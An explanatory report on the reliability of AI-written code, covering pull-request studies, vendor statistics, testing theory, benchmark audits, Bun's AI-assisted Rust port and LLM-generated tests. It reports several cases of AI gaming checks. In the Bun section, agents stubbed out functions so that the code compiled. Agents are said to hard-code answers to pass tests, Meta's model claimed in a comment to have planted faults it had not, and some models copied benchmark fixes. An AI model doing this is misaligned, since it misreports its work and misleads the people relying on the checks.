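In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to detect potential breaking changes in pull requests to Python projects. They applied it to 60,324 patches, each containing the edits to one file in one saved change. The table gives the share of patches with at least one potential breaking change.

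| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

The paper's abstract presents the overall rates as results for code generation, but they cover all five kinds of change. The title also slightly oversimplifies the findings. Ferdous and colleagues consider agents more reliable at "generative" work, which includes features, fixes and performance improvements, but agents had over four times the human rate of breaking changes in performance work.

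The overall human rate mostly reflects new features. It is so close to the human rate for features that features must make up at least 86% of the human patches. Human pull requests were also larger, averaging about 36 patches each, compared with about five for agents. Human pull requests with any breaking changes had about 13 of them on average, compared with 1.5 for agents. A few very large human pull requests could therefore strongly influence the results. Counting pull requests instead of patches reduces this problem, and agents still did better overall, with potential breaking changes in 11.3% of their pull requests, compared with 21.2% of people's.

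Many breaking changes are deliberate. A developer who adds a feature may alter a function and update everything that uses it, and the detection program cannot distinguish this from an accident. Two reviewers checked 94 of its detections and confirmed more than 90% of them as breaking changes, but this does not show that anything had failed.

Refactoring is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does, so a breaking change there is more likely to be a mistake, or at least a surprise to whoever depends on the code. Agents' higher rate of breaking changes in refactoring is therefore more worrying than people's higher rate in new features, especially for organisations that mostly maintain old systems.

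### Figures from companies that sell tools

Vendors have records from private companies that academic researchers rarely see, but they also have products to sell. Ferdous and colleagues cite a study by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. The study covered 470 open-source pull requests and reported 1.7 times more issues in AI-generated code than in human-written code. Reviewers can still correct issues in a pull request, so this figure does not measure failures in production.

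The worst figures on production come from Faros, which sells a platform for tracking companies' use of AI coding tools and what they spend on it. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the period of highest use, incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, monthly incidents were 57.9% higher, and bugs per developer were 54% higher.

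Incident records are better evidence than developers' impressions. But Faros benefits if AI's risks appear both serious and hard to see without a tracking platform, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. Its comparison also has no control group. Periods of high AI use probably tend to come later, so other changes over time, such as user growth or more careful recording of incidents, could also have raised the count.

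These figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose 242.7% while total incidents rose 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%, not 243%.

Faros may have averaged the percentage changes of separate organisations, which could explain the gap. In a hypothetical example, two firms each merge 100 pull requests in both periods. Incidents rise from one to six at the first firm, an increase of 500%, and stay at 50 at the second. The average increase in incidents per pull request is 250%, but the two firms together have only about 10% more incidents. Faros does not explain the gap in its summary, so the 242.7% figure is weak evidence that a typical change has become more than three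 times as dangerous.

Faros reports that the ratio of incidents to merged pull requests has more than tripled. In its heading, Faros describes this as the probability of an incident for each merged change, but it corrects this in the text below, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents are unrelated to the latest change.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r, attributes a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents to DORA's 2026 ROI report. But both figures match Faros's and come from Faros's data. The misattribution may have come from a page such as Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which presents the company's own results in an article about DORA's.

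The same blog post mentions a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%. That rise describes DORA's illustrative firm, and InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) correctly calls it an assumed rate.

DORA has a commercial interest too. It belongs to Google Cloud, which sells AI services and the platforms they run on, and the ROI report advertises an average return of 727% over three years for customers of Google Cloud's AI. DORA mainly advises investing in good internal platforms and engineering practices, arguing that AI magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros disputes this, reporting that teams with mature practices had the same rise in bugs and incidents as other teams.

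Both sides of this disagreement could be right, because good practices may help a team get more from AI without making its releases more stable. The gains that DORA links to good practices are mostly in areas such as team performance and individual effectiveness. For example, AI use was more strongly linked with team performance where people often used rollback, but DORA acknowledges that relying on rollback does not directly reduce instability.

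### Why the results differ

The studies count different events. DORA's respondents report failed releases, Kraishan counts reverts, Ferdous and colleagues count altered interfaces, and Faros counts incidents. One change can look good on some measures and bad on others. If an agent adds a feature without touching existing functions, it makes no breaking change, but the feature may still overload a database. Maintainers may also revert a sound change because they no longer want the feature.

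A study can also miss failures that happen after its follow-up period ends. The faulty fix to Microsoft 365's gateway servers ran for more than three months before it brought the system down. A study that followed changes for 90 days would have counted it as a success. Kraishan's results therefore provide little evidence about latent defects, whether agents or people introduced them.

All the pull requests in the three repository studies date from before August 2025, and the companies behind the agents have since released newer models. Better models may make fewer mistakes on the same task, but people may also give them harder tasks and check the results less carefully, so the failure rate could rise or fall. Faros's figures are more recent, which might explain part of the difference, but they also come from different organisations and measure different things, so the comparison can't isolate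 the effect of newer models.

Revert rates from popular open-source projects are also a doubtful guide to critical software. A bank may have stricter tests and slower releases, which would catch more faults, but it may also have decades-old code that few people understand. DORA's ROI report cites Stanford University research that found AI raised productivity by 35–40% on simple tasks in new code, but often by 10% or less in complex old code. The research didn't measure failures. Still, if AI helps less with old code because it understands that code less well, the open-source revert rates may understate how often AI-written changes would fail at a bank.

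### Failures per change and total failures

Expected harm depends on the number of changes as well as the share that fail, so an AI agent can be more reliable than a person and still cause more failures overall if it makes enough additional changes.

The number of reverts a team has depends on how many changes it merges as well as on its revert rate. At the human rate in Kraishan's figures, 100 merged changes lead to 11.5 reverts. A team using Codex would reach that number after 188 merged changes, and a team using Devin after 79. These comparisons assume that the rates would hold in other teams and would not worsen as reviewers became busier.

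In DORA's survey, heavier AI users reported both delivering more and having higher instability. Instability is measured relative to the number of releases, so if both answers are accurate, the total number of failures rose by more than the instability measure alone suggests.

In Faros's 2025 and 2026 data, bugs per developer rose with AI use, but bugs per pull request fell in the first dataset and rose in the second. In the 2025 data, pull requests per developer rose 98% and bugs per developer rose 9%, so there were about 45% fewer bugs per pull request. In the 2026 data, pull requests per developer rose 16.2% and bugs per developer rose 54%, so there were about a third more bugs per pull request. The same doubts about averages apply here, and the two datasets may cover different companies, so the reversal does not prove that AI-written code got worse.

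## What tests and proofs can establish

Most changes go through automated tests before anyone reviews them, so tests strongly affect how many defects escape. A test has an input, such as a sum of money to pay out; an execution, in which the program runs on that input; and an oracle, the means of judging whether the result is right. The oracle is often an expected answer that an engineer wrote down beforehand, but it can also be a rule, a second program or a person looking at a screen.

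Any of these can let a defect through. In the earlier bank example, the stand-in for the fraud check answered instantly, so the tests never ran the new lines of code. A stand-in that took three seconds would have run them, but the test might still have passed, because the engineer intended the program to hold a transfer when the check took that long, and an oracle that checks for a held transfer would accept the result. Someone would still have had to ask how many held transfers the bank could handle on payday.

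### A missing cent

Suppose a function splits a sum of money among three accounts. It divides the total by three, drops any fraction of a cent, and pays the result into each account. An engineer tests it with 90 cents, expecting 30 cents in each account, and the test passes. With 100 cents, the function pays 33 cents into each account and leaves one cent unpaid.

A property-based test replaces the expected answer with a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates the inputs. Here the rule could be that the parts sum to the total. That rule fails at 100 cents and at every other total that isn't a multiple of three. If the program picks ten totals at random, there is about a 1 in 59,000 chance that all ten are multiples of three and the test misses the defect.

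The rule is still too weak, because a function that pays out 100, 0 and 0 also satisfies it. Adding a second rule, that no two parts differ by more than one cent, leaves only 34, 33 and 33 in some order. The rules don't specify which account gets the extra cent, so the bank has to decide. If it always picks the first account, that customer gains slightly over many payments.

Random inputs work well here because two thirds of all totals trigger the defect. They would almost never find a defect that occurred for only one account number in a billion.

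### What each kind of test catches

Unit tests are fast and good at finding faulty logic, such as the missing cent, if somebody picks the right input. They can't show that two pieces of code handle the same data differently. If the splitting function returns cents and the program that records payments reads the number as dollars, both can pass their unit tests while a customer who is owed 33 cents receives $33. An integration test that runs both programs would catch this, but one that replaces the second program with a stand-in might not.

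After the engineer fixes the missing cent, she can keep the 100-cent case as a regression test. Such a test catches old faults that return and accidental changes in behaviour, but it passes whenever the software behaves as it did before, even if that behaviour was wrong.

Load tests find faults that a single request doesn't reveal, including some that build up slowly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) gives an example from Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript. Version 1.3.14 failed to release about 3 MB of memory each time it packaged a project. That is harmless once, but after 2,000 repetitions in one process it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the repaired version. The load also has to resemble real use, and it didn't in the tests that missed Microsoft 365's lock contention.

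Differential tests give two programs the same input and compare the results, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, describes how his team tested a new tool that checks code for type errors, such as text where a number belongs. The tool passed all 51,210 official TypeScript conformance tests, but the team thought these "aren't enough" for such a complex program. The team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, for example by leaving out required packages, and compared the tool's error messages with those of the official checker. Each error had to match in file, line, column and error code. For one project, the two programs reported the same 596 errors across 16 configurations.

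Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that they are correct when one derives from the other. The new tool is a port of the official checker (a translation into another programming language), so it may match the original perfectly and still repeat its mistakes. Repeating mistakes is acceptable if the aim is compatibility, but it would not be for a bank that wants to know whether its interest calculation is right.

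The reference program in a differential test can also be a poor model. Before sending data, a program should check a server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. In version 1.4.1, Bun's developers changed a function because it could check the certificate against a name in the request, which in some applications comes from a user, instead of the name in the web address. They described the old behaviour as an insecure default, but it matched a module in Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace, so a differential test against that module would have passed.

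### How much a run of passes proves

If each run of a program fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 30,000, that chance is just under 5%. So if 30,000 runs all pass, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or more is hard to believe, and statisticians say that p is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In general, if n runs all pass, p is below about 3/n with the same confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

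The table applies the rule to a hypothetical bank that makes a million payments a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on p | Failed payments a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The rule holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running the 90-cent test 30,000 times doesn't show whether the code works for 100 cents. A suite of 30,000 different tests doesn't meet the condition either, because engineers choose test cases for their difficulty or convenience, not for how often they occur in real use. Even results from real use can be misleading if conditions later change. Microsoft 365's faulty fix had surely handled far more than 30,000 requests before its conditions changed.

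Strictly speaking, the count of test runs also restarts with every change, because the altered program is a new program. A team that makes 200 changes a week would need 30,000 runs for each one. In practice, engineers assume that a small change leaves most of a program's behaviour intact. This is usually true, but it was not true of the repair to one device in West US.

The rate of large outages is often better measured per day or per year than per payment. To be 95% confident that it will have fewer than one major outage per decade, a bank would need about 30 years without one, on unchanged software and with unchanged customers, and no bank can collect that evidence.

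Aviation has the same problem in a more extreme form. A common target for aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

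They also considered whether engineers could reduce the testing needed by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. To show that joint failures are that rare, engineers would have to test the versions together, which takes as many runs as testing a single program to the same standard.

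Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how a long run without failure should change an observer's beliefs. If the observer starts with almost no other information and the program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is only about one half. A thousand hours without failure is therefore weak evidence that the program will survive a million more. They also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products or a careful development process, but found none that could rigorously establish such high levels of dependability. Their argument still allows for designs that rely less on the software, for example by adding a simpler backup that works in a different way.

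### Error handling that nobody tested

Despite these limits, testing may still catch many bad failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five programs that store and process data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that data was lost or that most or all users lost the service.

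In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the program detected an initial error but handled it badly. In 58%, simple tests of the error-handling code would have revealed the fault. In some of these, the handler was empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. Error handling gets little testing because errors seldom happen during development and somebody has to cause them on purpose, and the bank's tests had the same gap.

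With 48 cases, the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 72%. The study also worked backwards from known failures. The test that would have caught a fault is easier to identify once the fault is known, and the engineers would also have had to write tests for many other errors that never caused trouble. Still, the finding supports a low-effort first step, in which a team lists the errors its program is supposed to handle and triggers each one.

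### When the oracle is wrong

A large test suite is only as good as its oracles. Some of the best evidence on how oracles fail comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks for measuring AI models. Each task comes from a fault that has since been fixed in an open-source Python project. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeds if the tests that came with the original fix pass and the older regression tests still do.

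OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, although three experts had screened every task when OpenAI created the set.

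The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A model could solve the problem correctly, give the function another name, and fail before any test ran. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description didn't mention. In one of these, the original fix dealt with three faults in a mathematical function and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

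The audit covered only tasks that a model had found hard, so these percentages apply only to those tasks. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. Selecting hard tasks is also much more likely to reveal tests that reject correct code than tests that accept faulty code, because a task looks easy when a model's faulty code passes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. This time, some of the tests were too lenient. Low-coverage tests, which an incomplete fix can pass, were the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

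In critical software, a test that accepts faulty code is more harmful than one that rejects good code, because the first lets a defect escape while the second wastes an engineer's time. The engineers found more than twice as many low-coverage tests as the agents did, which is a concern because such tests can accept faulty code. The engineers and agents disagreed least about whether a task had any flaw, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

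OpenAI sells the models that these tests measure, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. But a separate audit supports its broad conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or tests that demand exact names.

A pass can be misleading even when the test is strict. By the agents' count, about 170 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks had flaws other than low coverage, most of which would tend to reject correct work. The best reported score was 80.3%, or about 144 failures in the whole set, so that model must have passed at least 26 of those 170 tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required or already known. In the older set, OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. The Decoder's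 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

The benchmark judges every possible fix using tests written to check one particular fix. A company does something similar when it rewrites an old program and relies on the old tests to show that the new version behaves the same way.

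### Rewriting Bun against its old tests

In May 2026, Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he was tired of its frequent memory faults. His account is detailed, but he has a stake in how the port is judged, because he works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model for the port.

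About 64 copies of the model worked at once. They translated the code file by file, keeping close to the original structure, and then repaired it until it compiled and passed Bun's tests. Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The tests made this possible because the team had written them in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Early in the final stage, 972 test files contained failures, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite passed on every platform and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

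A weaker oracle would have allowed much worse results. When the first goal was to make the code compile, the agents replaced some faulty functions with stubs, which compile but do none of the work, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this. If the compiler had been the only check, the program could have looked finished while doing very little.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat the project. His conditions include an engineer who knows the code very well and a suite so strong that "when the test suite passes, you know it works". Bun's own suite didn't quite meet the second condition. By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions that the port had introduced and the suite had missed.

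Many of these came from lines that look almost the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, the original code updated a record inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the update in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs it in the debug version, which developers use, but not in the release version that users get, so a test on the debug version could not have found the fault.

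Another regression came from a temporary value in the port that nobody had replaced. It reduced the capacity of Bun's list of long filenames from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A suite of small test projects would never get near either number. In a third case, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text, but the new one crashed on it.

Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixed, so the port may have been worthwhile despite its 19 regressions. But those 19 are only the ones found by July, before the first stable release on 20 August. The next release fixed 202 issues, without a breakdown of which ones came from the port. Sumner's team has also added fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. By July, it had run Bun's file-reading code 100 billion times and led to about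 15 proposed fixes.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claim that the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, but doesn't confirm it. Sumner's statement that nobody skipped or deleted any tests doesn't rule out edits. Some edits would be legitimate, such as correcting a test that made a limit of the old version a requirement. One old test required an error from a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

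The Rust version has mostly worked well in production. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to it in June, and Sumner reports that few users noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy. Prisma, a cloud provider, found that the Rust version behaved better than the previous stable release under the conditions that matter for its service, though it wants people to keep reviewing the translated code. However, both companies chose to adopt the new version, so they are not a random sample of users.

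After the port, Bun's developers also began to rely more on tests they had not written. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of Node.js's own tests Bun passes. It passes 403 of 415 for the module that handles web requests, but only 22 of 110 for the one that connects debugging tools. A single pass rate for all of Bun would hide the fact that somebody who uses only the first module can be fairly confident that Bun will work for them, while somebody who needs the second should expect trouble.

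### What the Rust compiler proves

Moving to Rust gave Bun a check that tests can't provide. Many of its old faults involved using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could do either. The check covers every possible input without running the program, so it amounts to a proof of one limited property.

The proof assumes that programmers have made sure that any code they mark as "unsafe" is correct. Marking code this way permits operations that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Bun's Rust code, or roughly 27,000 lines, was in unsafe blocks in July. Piirainen, a long-time user, argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of these blocks suggests the rewrite did not deliver the memory safety that was its purpose. Sumner replies, in effect, that most of the blocks are a single line, that many are needed to call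 older C and C++ libraries, and that the number will fall.

Piirainen is right that a mistake in an unsafe block can undermine the guarantee elsewhere. But the Zig version did not separate unsafe code from the rest, so a reviewer looking for memory faults had to consider all of it. Checking 27,000 marked lines is a lot of work, but much less than checking half a million.

Memory safety also rules out only a narrow class of errors. All the regressions compiled, and a Rust function can get a sum wrong by a cent as easily as a function in any other language. The guarantee can also turn a hidden fault into an outage. In the filename case, the smaller limit exposed an old mistake that made the program try to write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig version on Linux and macOS would have overwritten other memory. Stopping is usually better because it doesn't corrupt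 data, but in a telephone network it would still cause an outage.

### Formal verification

Formal verification extends this approach to other properties. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step.

The splitting function is simple enough to prove correct by hand. The specification requires that the three parts sum to the total and that no two differ by more than one cent. Any total in cents can be written as 3q + r, where q is a whole number and r is 0, 1 or 2. The function pays q cents into each account and one extra cent into each of the first r accounts. The parts then sum to 3q + r, which is the total, and each part is either q or q + 1. The function therefore meets the specification for every total, including amounts that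 no test would try. For 100 cents, q is 33 and r is 1, which gives 34, 33 and 33.

The proof assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers can be any size. If the computer stores amounts in a common 32-bit format, it can hold at most 2,147,483,647 cents, about $21 million, and a larger total may turn into a negative number. Engineers can include this limit in the proof, but they also have to trust the compiler, the processor and the program that supplies the total. If that program sends dollars instead of cents, the function will split the wrong amount even though the proof is valid.

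In a proof, the specification defines correct behavior, as the oracle does in a test, so it can be wrong in the same ways. If it required only that the parts sum to the total, an engineer could prove that a function that splits 100 into 100, 0 and 0 was correct.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, showed that formal proof can work for a real system by proving that the C code of a small operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines, matched its specification. They listed their assumptions, including that the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct. The proofs took about 20 person-years, which explains why most companies have never tried anything similar.

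Later evidence suggests that faults in verified software tend to lie in the assumptions behind the proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested three research systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs that would have affected users. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

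AI could make proofs much easier to produce. A language model can try many proofs, and the checker rejects the invalid ones, so the model doesn't have to be reliable. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates can't be used to rank the languages. Newer models can probably do better, but most of the tasks were small compared with an operating system or a payments program.

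If proofs took less work, people would still have to write the specifications. If a model writes the specification too, the result may be easy to prove but omit what the bank needed. For the payments program, a natural specification is that the program either sends every transfer or holds it for inspection within two seconds. An engineer or a model could prove that the faulty change always meets this specification, even though it would hold every transfer on payday.

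## When AI writes the tests or reviews the code

AI models can write tests and review pull requests much faster than engineers can, so they could ease the strain that AI-written code puts on testing and review. How much they help depends on what information a model uses to judge correct behaviour, and on whether it misses the same defects as the other checks.

### Tests that record a fault as correct

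A typical test generator gives a language model the code, often with the latest change marked, and asks it to write tests. The generator runs each test and returns any error messages to the model, which revises the test until it passes and covers the required lines. The generator discards tests that never pass.

When a model generates tests from existing code, it uses that code as the oracle, the standard for correct output. For example, if a faulty function splits 100 cents into three payments of 33, a model that sees only this code may write a test that expects 33 cents in each account. The test passes and becomes part of the suite. When an engineer later fixes the missing cent, the test fails, and she has to work out whether her fix or the test is wrong.

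A model might detect the missing cent and write a test that fails. But the generator would then have the model revise the test, or discard it, so the procedure removes the tests that reveal the fault.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. They then ran each test on both the faulty and correct versions.

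| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary test generator keeps only tests that pass on the code it is given. Of those tests, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the planted fault, so they would fail once somebody fixed it. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the function raised an error when called in the default way, and the generated test required that error.

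These percentages apply only to code with a fault that the existing tests miss. If one change in 50 had such a fault and each change got one generated test, between one in 600 and one in 300 of those tests would enforce a fault. The faults were also artificial, such as a swapped comparison sign. A stronger model might do better.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, and 83–91% of them still enforced the fault at the end. That result depends heavily on the study's design, because the researchers put the same fault back into every later version and nobody in the simulation read the tests. The developers' own later tests, which are more informative, would have exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

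Models also tend to rely on the code's behaviour when they judge existing tests. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model became less accurate at recognising correct assertions when the code had a bug. It rejected one assertion on the grounds that the method should return −2, a value it had taken from the code.

A similar problem can arise when one model writes both the code and the tests. If it takes a request to "split the payment equally" to mean dropping the leftover cent, its tests will probably accept code that does so. AI agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by returning the expected answer only for the input the test uses.

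### Planting faults to measure the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

For the corrected splitting function, one mutant might divide by four instead of three, and another might never pay out the leftover cents. The 90-cent test detects the wrong divisor but not the missing cents, because 90 divides evenly by three, so the score is 50%. Adding the 100-cent test raises the score to 100%.

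Line coverage, a more common measure, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. If a single line calculates each payment, including any extra cent, the 90-cent test runs that line, so the line counts as covered. The mutation score reveals that the test doesn't check the extra cent.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. No program can identify all of them, so a perfect score may be impossible.

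Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, uses mutants, copies of code with deliberately planted faults, to decide which tests to write. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH that the team ran in late 2024. They gave a language model an example of a past privacy fault and asked it to plant similar faults in 10,795 classes, which are units of code, from Meta's apps and devices. In 9,095 cases, the altered code compiled and passed every existing test. From these, the tool kept the 4,660 mutants that differed from the original code and that a model judged to behave differently. It then generated 571 tests that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant, or about one for every eight mutants.

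Of these tests, 277 covered no new lines of code, so a generator that kept only tests that added coverage would have discarded nearly half. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but the rate was 56% at WhatsApp and 90% at Messenger. Foster and colleagues attribute this gap to team culture, so the acceptance rate depends partly on who reviews the tests. It also doesn't show how many real faults the tests later caught.

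In 93 of a sample of 381 mutants, the model that was supposed to plant a fault only added a comment saying it had introduced one. These comments could mislead the model that looked for equivalent mutants, which found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. When an ordinary program first stripped out the comments and removed identical copies, the combined system found 96%.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports higher mutation scores, about 89%, on two collections of Java programming exercises. Meta's task was harder because it involved large systems and targeted only faults that existing tests missed.

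ACH assumes that the current code is correct, so it can protect against future faults while preserving an old one.

### Tests for a single change

A test has to fail on the new code to stop a fault before it merges. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes tests for one proposed change and then discards them. A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer intended, and lists what could go wrong. The tool plants those mistakes in the old version of the code, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the engineer's change. If a test passes on the unmodified old version and fails on the new one, the code's behaviour has changed in a way that resembles one of the listed mistakes.

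This method produced such a test for 7.9% of the changes it examined. A simpler method that treated the whole change as a planted fault did so for 4.0%, and ACH, which does not take the new change into account, did so for 1.6%.

Most of these failures were false alarms, because engineers often alter behaviour on purpose. Meta filtered them using models from three companies and fixed rules that discarded, for example, tests that had failed because a test machine was down. It contacted engineers about 41 of the remaining failures. Eight were real faults, and by Meta's analysis four of those would have caused severe failures in production. That is a rate of about 20%, though with so few cases the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

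Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each false alarm. Meta described the change in behaviour to them and asked whether they expected it, instead of sending them a test to debug.

Becker and colleagues say the filtering cut human work by 70%. They report that the models were right more than 98% of the time when they gave a failure the lowest scores, but concede that rejecting every failure would score about as well because real faults were so rare. They believe the filter discarded no real faults.

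In the bank's case, a test might show that a transfer used to go through when the fraud check took three seconds, but that the program now holds it. If asked, the engineer would say she expected this, because she wrote the code to do it. The method also can't find faults that were already in the old version, or faults in a new feature, which has no earlier behaviour to compare with.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

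Suppose a bank uses two AI reviewers, and each misses 20% of defects. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4% of defects. The real figure can be much higher, because some defects are harder to see than others.

Let θ (theta) be the chance that a reviewer of this kind misses a given defect. It is low for an obvious mistake and high for an obscure one. If two similar reviewers work separately, both miss the defect with probability θ². The average over all defects is:

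E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between defects. The term (E[θ])² is the prediction if the reviewers were independent. Variance is never negative, so two similar reviewers can't do better than that prediction on average, and they match it only if every defect is equally hard to find.

Eckhardt and Lee derived this result at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which studies systems that run several programs written to one specification and take a majority vote. Their θ was the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Applying it to reviewers and tests is an analogy, but the algebra is the same.

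Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of easy defects, which make up 80% of the total, and 80% of hard defects, which make up the other 20%. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all defects (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8). Both miss the same defect 13% of the time (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), more than three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

The reason is that hard defects make up most of what one reviewer leaves behind. Out of 100 defects, a reviewer misses four easy ones and 16 hard ones. A similar reviewer who then looks at those 20 misses 13 of them, a miss rate of 65% instead of 20%. Adding still more reviewers helps slowly:

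| Similar reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.6% |

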